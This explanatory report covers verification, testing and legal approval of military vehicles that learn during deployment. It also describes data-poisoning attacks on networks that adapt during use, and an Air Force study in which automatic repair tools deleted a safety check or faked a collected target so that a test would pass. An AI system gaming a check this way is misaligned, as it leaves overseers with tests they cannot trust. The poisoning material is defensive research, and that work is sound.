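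Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two main responses to Rohrs. Some researchers kept the learning rule but required varied commands, while others changed the rule. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that projection, which confines the adjustable settings to a fixed range, keeps a simple system bounded for a class of behaviours left out of its model, including Rohrs's example. On the quadcopter, capping the gain at 10 would keep it below 15.7 however long the noise lasted.

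That ceiling depends on the motor delay. A gain of 10 is safe only if the delay is less than 0.16 seconds, and with a ceiling of 10, an aircraft whose damage requires a gain of 12 cannot recover. The theorem also covers only systems with one main variable, while a real aircraft has many. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the models behind adaptive controllers are approximations that may hold only near one operating condition. Once designers include neglected behaviour and physical limits, the guarantees no longer cover every starting condition.

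Newer designs keep proofs manageable by restricting what a network can affect. Neural-Fly changes only its coefficients as it learns, which resembles adjusting θ, and the 2026 sliding-mode aircraft controller limits the size of its network's correction. Neither approach would cover an aircraft that changes all of its network's weights.

### The X-15 and later flight trials

An adaptive controller contributed to a fatal crash of the X-15 long before these proofs existed. The X-15 was a crewed rocket aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force used for research. According to *The X-15 Airplane* (Dana, 1993), it reached 108 kilometres and 6.7 times the speed of sound over almost 200 flights. Control surfaces that barely work in the thin air at the top of a flight become very powerful on the way down, so a single fixed gain suits only part of the flight.

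One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, it kept its gains as high as it could without making the aircraft unstable. It monitored its own output for oscillations of about one cycle every two seconds, lowered the gains when the oscillations passed a threshold, and raised them otherwise. Pilots generally rated it as good as or better than the fixed controllers in the other two aircraft, particularly during re-entry.

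On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the controls as the X-15-3 climbed through 26 kilometres. The aircraft drifted off its heading, passed its peak of 81 kilometres pointing 15 degrees to the right, and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot recovered from the spin at 36 kilometres but was then diving upside down. The MH-96 adaptive control system began to oscillate steadily and prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 20 kilometres, killing the pilot.

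Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, representing the disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, dived, spun and oscillated much as the real one had. They concluded that the fault made the aircraft's behaviour differ so much from the controller's model that adjusting the gains could not compensate. The simulation did not reproduce everything. For example, the pilot's planned wing-rocking was not excessive in the simulation, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin. The 80 per cent figure is also an assumption, so the study offers a plausible explanation of the crash but does not rule out others.

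The crash also shows that a good flight record can rule out very little. Even 200 flights without a failure would have ruled out only failure rates above 1.5 per cent, and the MH-96 flew on just one of the three aircraft.

Dydek and colleagues then gave the simulated aircraft a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof, and the aircraft survived the same fault. They claim that all 200 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. This goes further than their evidence, because they knew what had gone wrong in 1967 and included loss of control effectiveness and the limits of the control surfaces in the new controller's equations, while the designers of the MH-96 had to prepare for a fault they had not seen.

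Adaptive control later flew on unmanned systems. In the late 1990s the US Air Force supported its use on the X-36, an unstable tailless aircraft, and on the JDAM guided bomb. Engineers found that they could avoid wind-tunnel tests costing $8 million to $10 million. They also found that the methods worked only when conditions changed slowly. Fast adaptation produced rapid oscillations in the control signal, which is consistent with the quadcopter's equations.

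In the 2000s NASA flew neural networks on a modified F-15, including one that adjusted its weights in flight while engineers simulated faults in the control surfaces. A test pilot aboard could switch the network off. Such trials can verify that a learning controller behaves acceptably with the faults, speeds and altitudes tested, but they do not show which weights the network would settle on after untested damage. NASA later tested adaptive controllers on a full-scale F-18. Pavlock, Larson and Less present such controllers as a possible safeguard against structural damage and failed control surfaces.

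### Checking each change before using it

A vehicle could check each change when it arises, rather than rely on advance proof that every possible change is safe. The most complete military example is PRINCESS, a project for the REMUS 600 underwater vehicle under a DARPA programme on long-lived software. In *Software Adaptation for an Unmanned Undersea Vehicle*, Pfeffer, Wu and colleagues describe a vehicle that loses battery power while searching the seabed for an object. It has to search as much of the area as it can and still get home.

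The vehicle's existing route planner had no settings for a battery failure. The researchers turned constants in its code into adjustable settings, ran the planner many times in simulation, and trained a neural network to choose good settings for each situation. When the battery fails, the network chooses new settings and the planner produces a new route. Before the vehicle follows that route, a program called a model checker calculates the chance that the vehicle will finish the search and return.

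For example, suppose a route has four legs and the battery holds 10 units of energy. Each leg uses 2 units with a probability of 80 per cent, or 3 units if the current is strong. The vehicle runs out if three or four legs are expensive:

chance of running out = 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ = 2.7 per cent

If the mission requires a 99 per cent chance of return, the checker rejects this route. The planner then gets a smaller energy allowance and proposes a three-leg route that uses at most 9 units. The real checker does a similar calculation for many combinations of position and battery level.

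If the vehicle's checker rejects every route in a fixed number of attempts, the vehicle either goes home or follows the last rejected route, depending on the policy its operators have chosen.

PRINCESS also dealt with failing sensors. It learned how the readings of different sensors relate, so a broken relationship pointed to a fault. The software then looked for the smallest set of failed sensors that would explain all the broken relationships, and estimated the missing readings from the remaining sensors.

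MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated the system independently, and Pfeffer and colleagues report that it adapted to degraded sensors, changed conditions and lost power. The evaluators simulated the battery failures. For the sensor test, they counted only cases in which the vehicle had ended more than 75 metres from its destination without adaptation. That is a fair way to measure how often adaptation saved a failing mission, but it could not detect cases where adaptation spoiled a mission that would otherwise have succeeded.

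The project verified less than the term "adaptive software" might suggest. Engineers trained the network before the mission, and the checker examined the route, not the network. The checker also used an energy model learned from simulated voyages, so the calculated chance of return would be wrong if a damaged battery drained in a way the model didn't include. *Charles River’s PRINCESS incorporates machine learning and probabilistic modeling*, an account by Charles River Analytics, which led the work, says the company wants to apply the methods to other software. Scale will be a problem, because converting the vehicle's navigation filter in the same way gave it at least ten times as many inputs.

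Verification can also miss a harmful change if its list of requirements is incomplete. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Embedding Verification Awareness in Self-Repairing Systems* (2019) describes experiments with automatic repair tools on a program in which a traveller collects targets while checking for enemies. One repair deleted the check for enemies, and another simply marked the first target as collected. Either could pass a test of only whether the traveller collected its target. The University of Tulsa researchers tried the tools within a framework they had built to estimate, before a system adopts a repair, the risk that the repair will violate a critical requirement.

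DARPA tried to turn this kind of checking into routine practice. Its *Assured Autonomy* says existing assurance methods are based on the assumption that a system does not learn after deployment. The alternative it proposes, "continual assurance", begins with a provisional case for safety at design time. Software then monitors, updates and evaluates that case as the vehicle and its surroundings change. This definition would suit a quadcopter that learns in flight, but the programme's underwater fault monitor was used only with a network that was no longer learning.

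### What US testers have to repeat

US military rules require retesting after a change, but they don't fit continuous learning well. Under Section 3 of the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, testers must confirm that changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests have not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible. They must also look for new "operating states".

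The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. A state transition matrix describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. An armed vehicle might have this one:

| From | To search | To track | To attack | To return home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | – | Only with approval | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | – | Yes |

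If an update adds a state, such as hiding from a jammer, the Pentagon's operational test office can order extra tests of that state. If an update changes the allowed transitions between states, for instance by letting the vehicle go directly from searching to attacking, the office may require new operational tests of the whole system. This sensibly matches the amount of testing to the size of the change, at least for software with few states.

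A neural network has no such list, and the definition can be read in two very different ways. If the "status of the system" includes the network's weights, a controller that updates them 50 times a second enters up to 60,000 new states in a twenty-minute flight, too many to test. If it includes only modes such as searching and tracking, the network could change completely without creating a new state. The general duty to retest changes would still apply, but the directive doesn't specify whether an adjustment during a mission counts as a change. A revision ordered in June 2026 could settle this.

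The more detailed rules are in the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect in December 2024. Unlike the directive, it isn't limited to weapons, so it could cover the scouting quadcopter. It requires testers to describe unexpected behaviour as a system "learns and changes its behavior based on the input data it operates within". Test plans must specify when, how and how often engineers train the models, including any training during the tests, and what retesting follows. The plans must also identify how performance is changing and how the changes relate to earlier results.

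Several of the manual's provisions would work well for learning between missions. Testers keep a separate set of data that developers never see, and they must add to it over time. They automate regression tests as far as possible, watch for drift in the data, and support a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual also warns that training a network repeatedly on the same data can produce different models. Because one good result may be luck, a team has to run a training process many times to verify it.

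The manual concentrates on supervised learning, where people supply the correct answers, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI. The department says it will update the text when test procedures for the excluded methods mature. The manual therefore covers a quadcopter that re-estimates its thrust, but not one that tries out new ways of flying and keeps the best. The manual doesn't ban the second kind of vehicle, but it leaves testers without agreed procedures for the kind of learning that most needs them.

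### Verifying the learner, the changes or the limits

Engineers can try to verify the learning rule, check every change on board, or limit what may change and verify the limits.

| What engineers verify | What they have achieved | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The learning rule | Stability proofs for controllers with a few adjustable numbers | Damage outside the equations, and networks that change all their weights |
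| Each change | Automatic checks of new routes for an underwater vehicle | Fast checks of new weights |
| The limits | A proof that a confined setting keeps simple systems bounded | Choosing limits that allow for unforeseen damage |

The main obstacle to checking new weights on board is time. Simulating every three-way combination of the quadcopter's 20 listed conditions takes nearly two and a half minutes. A controller that retrains every five seconds would produce 28 more versions before the first check finished. The aircraft could fly the last approved version while testing a new one and switch every few minutes, but that would be too slow after sudden damage. The flight computer may also be slower than the simulator on the ground.

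Limits work best when the system can change very little. If the quadcopter may adjust only its estimate of lost thrust, between 0 and 30 per cent, testers can try that whole range in small steps. They also have to test the estimate while it is changing, because a controller that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable when the setting changes quickly. Testers cannot cover a neural network's weights this way. RAPTOR's controller is tiny, with 2,084 weights, but allowing each weight just two values would give about 10^627 combinations. Designers have to limit the network's output instead, using a conventional controller or a run-time monitor.

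The practical choice for the quadcopter is to combine the methods. Engineers could prove that its thrust estimator is stable, confine the estimate to a tested range, and retrain the image network only on the ground. A controller that rewrites itself in flight would have to depend almost entirely on a monitor, because no proof or test described here covers the versions it might produce. Even the thrust estimator could settle on a wrong value within its tested range if a gyroscope failed.

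## Can a system tell good lessons from bad ones in the field?

The quadcopter's gyroscopes correct what it learns about its own motion, but it seldom receives feedback on whether an object it classified as a truck was one. Machine-learning engineers call a source of correct answers a teacher, and the aircraft usually has no teacher for object recognition in the field.

### Two hundred decoys

Suppose a unit's quadcopters photograph 800 trucks and 200 inflatable decoys of a new kind along a road, and the image network labels all 1,000 objects trucks. A frozen network would make the same 200 mistakes. But if the aircraft retrain the network on its own labels, they add 200 wrong examples to the training data, and the network becomes more confident that the decoys are trucks.

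The arithmetic for one decoy picture shows why. The network gives the picture a score s, converts it to a confidence p that the object is a truck, and adjusts the score after seeing a label:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

new s = old s + η × (label − p)

The label is 1 for a truck and 0 for a decoy. If η is 1 and the network starts at 80 per cent confidence, training on its own label of 1 adds 0.2 to the score in the first step and raises the confidence to 93 per cent after ten steps. A label of 0 from an analyst at the start would cut the confidence to 64 per cent in one step, but there is no analyst on board. The network's outputs match its own labels in all 1,000 cases, so the only error it can calculate keeps shrinking while the true error stays at 20 per cent.

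Engineers often try to prevent this by retraining only on labels that the network gives with high confidence. This filter removes blurred pictures but not good decoys. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection, describes a loop in which the filter selects biased predictions, retraining makes the network more confident in them, and more biased predictions then pass the filter. According to *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026), modern networks are systematically overconfident, and their confidence matches their accuracy even less well under distribution shift. Those are the conditions in which the filter is most needed. Malware-detection researchers, who also face an adversary, call the result of such retraining "self-poisoning", a term used in *ADAPT* (2025).

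A decoy share of 20 per cent is not extreme. Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) counts 5,131 Shahed-type drones launched that month, about 40 per cent of them decoys. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* reports that Russia is importing inflatable tanks and aircraft, some costing a few hundred dollars, and that manufacturers advertise models with imitation heat and radar signatures. According to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*, Russian troops have also put uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns on pickup trucks, probably to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. Nobody has reliable data on whether the mannequins work.

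The correct label can arrive late and from outside the system. In January 2026 a Russian drone hit what looked like an F-16 at a Ukrainian airfield, and some Russians cheered, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026). The drone had already destroyed itself by the time open-source analysts and its own unit confirmed that the target was a mock-up, according to SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026).

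A lesson that was true when it was learned can also become false. Ukrainian forces first saw a Shahed carrying a real air-to-air missile in late 2025 and learned to treat such drones as priority targets. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia has since fitted others with fake missiles, so forces that follow the same lesson now waste interceptors.

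A vehicle can partly make up for the lack of a teacher by checking other evidence. An infrared camera may show that a truck has no warm engine, suggesting a decoy, and an object that has moved by the next flight is probably not an inflatable one. But a real truck that has been parked for a while is also cold and still, and an enemy who knows which signals the vehicle checks can imitate those too.

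### What happens over millions of pictures

Test-time adaptation means retraining a network on unlabelled inputs during use. Most early trials were too short to reveal slow damage, so *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested each method on 7.5 million images whose noise and blur changed gradually. All but one of the leading methods ended up less accurate than the same network without retraining. The crude remedy of restoring the original weights every 1,000 steps worked best.

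Newer methods hold up better. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, repeated the test at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each version assigned to the correct one of 1,000 categories. PALM, ETA and ROID are published adaptation methods.

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
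| PALM | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with selective resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Learning without labeled examples can therefore greatly improve a network's accuracy or reduce it to chance. It works when the error is general, such as blur that affects every picture in the same way, because the network can correct for it without labels for the individual pictures.

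Lim and colleagues triggered the selective resets in the last row when the network's answers became more concentrated in a few categories than usual, which tends to happen when a network is failing. Each reset restored the layers nearest the output. The concentration of answers tracked accuracy closely, but without true labels it cannot distinguish a failing network from an unusual scene. If the quadcopter reports only trucks for ten minutes, its network may have failed, or the quadcopter may have found a convoy. Resetting on a false alarm did little harm in these tests and even improved accuracy. However, the tests did not include attempts to deceive the network, and 200 decoys among 800 trucks would not necessarily trigger a reset.

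### Forgetting old lessons

Learning a correct lesson can still make a system worse at tasks it learned earlier. Researchers first described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in the late 1980s. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks, and training on a new task changes those weights even when the old tasks depend on them.

Two weights are enough to show it. Suppose recognising boats requires w₁ = 1, recognising trucks under nets requires w₁ + w₂ = 4, and both weights start at 1. Ordinary training on trucks raises both equally, to 2 and 2. The network now recognises the trucks, but w₁ has moved away from the value that boats need. Setting the weights to 1 and 3 would have satisfied both tasks, and engineers have several ways of steering training there:

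- Replay mixes stored boat pictures into the new training, so any move in w₁ shows up as an error.
- Weight protection estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones.
- Partial adaptation freezes w₁ and trains only w₂, or adds new weights for the new task.

None of them helps if the new task needs w₁ = 3. At best, the network can then compromise, or keep separate weights for each task and work out which to use.

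Replay is the easiest to fit on a vehicle, since two thousand pictures of 200 kilobytes each take up only 400 megabytes. However, an enemy who captures the vehicle also captures the pictures. Weight protection suits the field less well because, as *TFGN* (2026) points out, it requires knowing where one task ends and the next begins, and an aircraft isn't told when the enemy changes camouflage. Neural-Fly's quadcopter and the LINC ground vehicle already use partial adaptation.

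Forgetting remains unsolved in large models. *TFGN* cites 2026 measurements in which large language models lost roughly 15 to 32 per cent of their earlier capability after training on a sequence of new tasks. *Thomson* (2026) describes a slow erosion of particular skills, which is harder to detect than the sudden collapses in older, smaller networks. Engineers on the ground routinely check for such losses by rerunning old tests, a practice called regression testing, but a vehicle learning in the field would have to carry those tests with it and stop to run them.

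### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also keep its old skills and stop acquiring new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of small tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder. Early on, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they learned about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

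In a second experiment, a network learned 100 image categories, five at a time, and kept practising the old ones so that forgetting would not affect the result. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and at 100 it was 5 per cent less accurate.

In the third experiment, the one closest to a vehicle, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk by trial and error while the researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. A standard learning method worked until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even when the friction never changed, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant failed every time. Most of the units in its network had stopped responding.

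At 50 decisions a second, the quadcopter would take 50 flights to reach 3 million steps. A ship learning at the same rate would pass 20 million steps in the first five days of a 90-day voyage. The simulated ant's numbers won't transfer exactly to either vehicle, but they suggest that a one-afternoon demonstration is weak evidence of how a system will behave over a long deployment.

Dohare and colleagues also found a remedy, continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at each step. It preserved the ability to learn for as long as they tested it, and penalizing large weights helped too, so the loss is not inherent in neural networks. But random resets give two vehicles with identical experience different weights, which makes testing harder.

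The usual practice in industry avoids both problems. When engineers have substantial new data, they train a new network from scratch on the old and new data together. This can cost millions of dollars for a large language model, but it is cheap for a controller as small as RAPTOR, which is a good reason to retrain between missions.

### Lessons that an enemy shapes

With a frozen network, an enemy can influence only the sensor readings, x. If the network learns, those readings also help set its future weights, w, so an enemy who controls part of what the vehicle sees also controls part of its training. The enemy might want to make the network worse at everything, or to cause one narrow error, such as ignoring a certain kind of vehicle. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) studies manipulation that leaves the network's other answers looking normal, so ordinary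 test pictures would not reveal it.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on networks that adapt during use. When 5 per cent of the pictures in a batch were malicious, the networks misread a picture the attacker had targeted but not altered in more than 92 per cent of attempts. The attacker could read the network's current weights and see the other pictures in the batch, which an enemy watching a drone from the ground cannot do.

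Su, Li and colleagues (2024) removed those advantages in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* and measured the damage again on three standard sets of degraded images. The table gives error rates in per cent. For attacks, it shows the worst result among those spread evenly over the test. Tent is an early and simple adaptation method.

| Version | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
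| Frozen | 43.8 | 46.2 | 82.1 |
| Tent, honest pictures | 19.7 | 60.3 | 63.5 |
| Tent, poisoned | 73.9 | 92.1 | 78.0 |
| ROID, honest pictures | 16.4 | 29.1 | 53.4 |
| ROID, poisoned | 19.1 | 32.3 | 59.9 |

The choice of method matters more than the decision to adapt. Poisoned Tent did far worse than the frozen network on two of the three sets, while poisoned ROID beat it on all three. Su and colleagues traced the difference to fairly simple precautions, including ignoring inputs the network is very uncertain about, checking altered copies of each picture, and averaging the weights over time so that no single batch can move them far. These attacks altered the pictures digitally, whereas an enemy in the field can usually alter only the scene, so he may do less damage. But he can also build decoys that exploit real confusion between objects, which the experiments did not include.

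The remedies for forgetting also offer some protection against poisoning. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) found that when a network keeps no old examples, poisoning one task also harms performance on the tasks before and after it, especially the earlier ones. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), stored clean examples kept a network from drifting all the way to the attacker's goal, and a network with frozen, pre-trained features stayed more accurate under attack than one trained from scratch.

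Freezing everything prevents this attack but still allows another. An enemy who captures one quadcopter can test a thousand paint schemes on its frozen network, find one that hides a truck, and use it against the whole fleet until the next release. Su and colleagues note that a network which changes with every input is harder to probe this way, although their own attacks on changing networks still worked. The paint scheme works equally well each time against a frozen network, but if the network learns from data it labels itself, the scheme may stop working or may work better each week, and engineers need the vehicle's whole history to find out why.

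### Sharing lessons across a fleet

The 2011 roadmap called for vehicles to pass on what they learned. DARPA has since funded research on this, including *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (2023), in which many small devices learn different tasks in parallel and exchange the results. The method was faster and considerably more accurate than earlier ones on a demanding set of image tasks. *Networked AI* (2026) still describes most continual learning as the work of isolated learners or small groups.

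Suppose a true lesson saves each aircraft two missions and a false one loses it eight. Adopting the lesson is then worthwhile only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be true. Sharing it with 100 aircraft multiplies the gain and the loss equally, so the threshold stays at 80 per cent. But sharing also leaves no aircraft without the lesson for comparison, and a false lesson then loses 800 missions instead of eight.

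The simplest safeguard is for the fleet to adopt a lesson only after several aircraft have reached it separately. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, three will agree on the same mistake at most once in 1,000 times. But aircraft with the same network do not make independent errors, so all of them will mistake the inflatable truck for a real one. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar failure in a language model that learned mathematics by treating its own most common answers as correct. Training increasingly rewarded agreement even when the answers were wrong. Labels from a fixed earlier version of the model kept the training stable, but an earlier version of the quadcopter's network would also mislabel the decoys. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from different sensors or from networks with different training.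 Even among aircraft with the same network, requiring agreement helps when the enemy has captured one and is using its radio to send false lessons.

The delay depends on how often the situation arises. If 100 aircraft each fly once a day and a new kind of jamming affects one flight in ten, three aircraft will meet it within a day. If it affects one flight in 1,000, the third confirmation takes about a month.

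Quarantine holds a lesson back while the new version runs alongside the approved one without controlling the aircraft, or flies on a few aircraft, as in a staged release. Collecting 20 relevant flights takes two days for the common jamming and 200 days for the rare one. Quarantine works for lessons whose failure is visible, such as a thrust correction that makes the aircraft wobble. It doesn't help with the decoys, because a network that misclassifies them as trucks still flies normally.

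A human analyst can provide the corrections that the system lacks. At 30 seconds a picture, she needs just over eight hours to check all 1,000 sightings. She can detect a problem much sooner by checking a random sample of 50, which takes 25 minutes and has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing none of the 200 decoys. If there were only ten decoys, the sample would miss them all 60 per cent of the time. She also has to recognise the decoys, which may require a second sensor or a report from someone on the ground. The work also has to be repeated. *Self-Validated Learning for Particle Separation* (2025) notes that people must label the starting examples for self-training again whenever the data shift.

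With the common jamming, agreement takes one day, quarantine two and review one, which adds four days to each lesson. By the simplest delay formula, the system would be out of date for another 14 per cent of the time if the enemy changes his method every 28 days, and another 57 per cent if he changes it every seven. In the seven-day case, commanders would have to decide which safeguard to drop. For lessons about recognition, they should keep the review and drop the other two.

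### A trial against a frozen model

The long tests by Press and Lim contained no deception, and Su's poisoning tests were short. A trial that combined the two would settle most of the dispute. Evaluators would run a frozen network and several learning networks on the same stream of pictures for months of simulated service. The stream would mix ordinary changes, such as snow and new camouflage, with deceptive ones. The evaluators would hold the true labels but never give them to the learning networks. A separate team would design the deceptions and know which networks learn. It would also need unlimited attempts against the frozen network, because a real enemy would have them.

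The main result would be each learner's gain over the frozen network in honest conditions, G, and its loss in deceptive ones, H. Learning then pays if the deceptive share of the time is below:

G / (G + H)

On Su's CIFAR10-C figures, Tent gains 24.1 points when the images are unpoisoned and loses 30.1 when they are poisoned, so it gives a net benefit if poisoning occurs less than about 44 per cent of the time. ROID gives a net benefit however often poisoning occurs. The formula counts all errors equally, which would be wrong for an armed vehicle, and it assumes that the damage ends when the deception does. Evaluators could test that assumption by following each period of deception with a period without it and measuring how long the learner takes to recover.

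Tests would need many repetitions because a single good run could be luck. In one of Lim's hard tests, ROID averaged 14.3 per cent correct, but its results typically varied by about 8 percentage points from one run to another.

The trial should also record when each learner first falls below the frozen network, because a commander could erase the learned changes before that point. The resets in Press's test came every 64,000 pictures, or almost 18 hours at one picture a second. A quadcopter that erased its changes after each twenty-minute flight would stay well within that interval, while a ship on a 90-day voyage would need to reset about 120 times.

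## Who may approve what a machine has learned, and who answers for it?

Somebody needs the authority to decide which lessons a vehicle keeps or erases, and somebody has to answer for a lesson that gets the wrong people killed. These questions matter most for weapons. Suppose a unit hangs a small bomb under the scouting quadcopter and lets the quadcopter's software choose which military trucks to attack.

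### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its Department of Defense requires its own legal reviews, including for modifications to autonomous weapons.

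A lawyer can review an artillery shell once, because every shell of that type does roughly the same damage. Whether an armed quadcopter is lawful to use depends much more on the network that identifies objects in its camera images than on its bomb. If the network often confuses ambulances with army trucks, a commander could not lawfully let it pick targets on a road that carries both, even if the bomb is legal. Retraining can change how often the network makes such mistakes, so it can invalidate the findings of an earlier review even when the aircraft's hardware stays the same.

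Article 36 does not define what makes a weapon "new". In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advised states to also review existing weapons whose function changes through modification. A quadcopter that re-estimates its rotor thrust keeps its function because it still attacks the same trucks, while one that learns to attack boats has a new function. A network retrained to recognise trucks under a new kind of camouflage is harder to classify. Its function has changed if that function is defined as telling trucks from everything else, but not if it is defined as attacking trucks.

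Small changes also add up. Suppose each weekly update changes the network's answer on a random 1 per cent of test pictures. No single update looks like a new weapon, but after a year the network would have changed its answer at least once on 41 per cent of the pictures. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the one that passed the legal review, as well as with last week's.

States could review every change. This would give the clearest approval, but no lawyer can review each change to a controller that changes 50 times a second, so the rule would in practice prevent on-board learning. It would also slow updates between missions. In a counter-drone memo of September 2026, Hegseth called for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, ExecutiveGov reports. Even a review that fast would lengthen a 14-day update to 24 days. If the enemy changed methods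 every 28 days, the software would be out of date 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without the review.

Lawyers could instead approve a range of changes in advance. For the thrust estimate, the range might be any loss between 0 and 30 per cent. Changes in recognition can't be limited by a single number like this, so the approval would have to set conditions on results. It might limit the network to listed types of truck and require each new version to label 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles without calling any of them military. A pass would show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate on such pictures is below 1 in 1,000.

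That test weakens each time engineers retry it. A version with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of passing, but if engineers submit 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The approval would need to limit the number of attempts or lengthen the test after each failure. A vehicle that learns in flight could carry the test pictures, but they would show only the kinds of civilian traffic that testers knew about before take-off.

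Forbidding changes after review is the simplest answer, and the one strict supporters of fixed behaviour would prefer, but it does not keep a review valid for ever. If reviewers approved a network for open desert, where nearly every truck is military, using it in a town could be unlawful even though its weights have not changed.

### When the Pentagon has to approve again

US policy requires approval by senior officials in addition to the legal review. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

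A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. The 2023 directive does not define "substantially differ". The table applies the rule to an armed quadcopter approved for attacking trucks in open desert.

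| Change | New senior approval? |
|---|---|
| The aircraft re-estimates its rotor thrust | Almost certainly not |
| Engineers retrain the network to see trucks under new nets | Unclear, because the algorithm changes but the targets do not |
| The enemy starts using inflatable decoys | Possibly, even if the software stays the same |
| The unit moves the aircraft to a city | Probably |
| Engineers add boats to the target list | Probably |

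In 2022, before the directive took this form, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, asked whether every retraining would send a weapon back through senior review, which could make a difficult process impossible. Its paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* proposed that senior officials approve the process for producing training data and testing updates, and list in advance the new features that would trigger another review. Car regulators treat software updates in a similar way.

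The 2023 text resolved only part of this. The word "substantially" implies that routine retraining does not need a new review, which removes the worst outcome. But the directive does not mention retraining in its rules on senior review, and it gives no measure of how different a network must be to need one. The service that owns the weapon decides whether to submit it for review, and can ask a working group for advice. A programme under time pressure therefore has a say in whether its own change counts as substantial.

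Senior officials could still adopt the CSIS proposal without rewriting the directive. Because the test refers to the scope of the earlier approval, they could define that scope to include specified kinds of retraining. Learning in flight would have to be approved this way, because three officials can't sign off on each change during a mission. Between missions, engineers could use an approved process to release routine updates without asking again, and investigators could check those updates against the written scope.

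Many systems that learn to recognise targets do not need this review. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons, in which an operator selects the targets, even if software finds, ranks and presents them. It also exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming weapons. If a person had to choose each truck for the quadcopter to attack, engineers could retrain the network that suggests trucks without a new review by the under secretaries. The testing and legal-review rules would still apply.

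Whether the directive applies also depends on what counts as a weapon. The original scouting quadcopter is unarmed, so it falls outside the directive even if its pictures lead to an air strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Retraining an image network at a data centre could then count as modifying a weapon. This extension makes sense for learning systems, because a false lesson about trucks does the same harm whether the network runs on the armed aircraft or on a computer that sends it targets.

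Before fielding, officials must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the weapon's environment, data and use. In practice, such monitoring may be less reliable. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the 10 officials the office surveyed did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but an approval that depends on noticing changes is worth little if nobody is assigned to look for them.

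In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Since the 2026 defence authorisation act, the department has had to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and give the reasons for it and its expected duration, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. They recommend requiring a further notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected. This would be particularly useful for a learning weapon, which may change a great deal during a year-long waiver.

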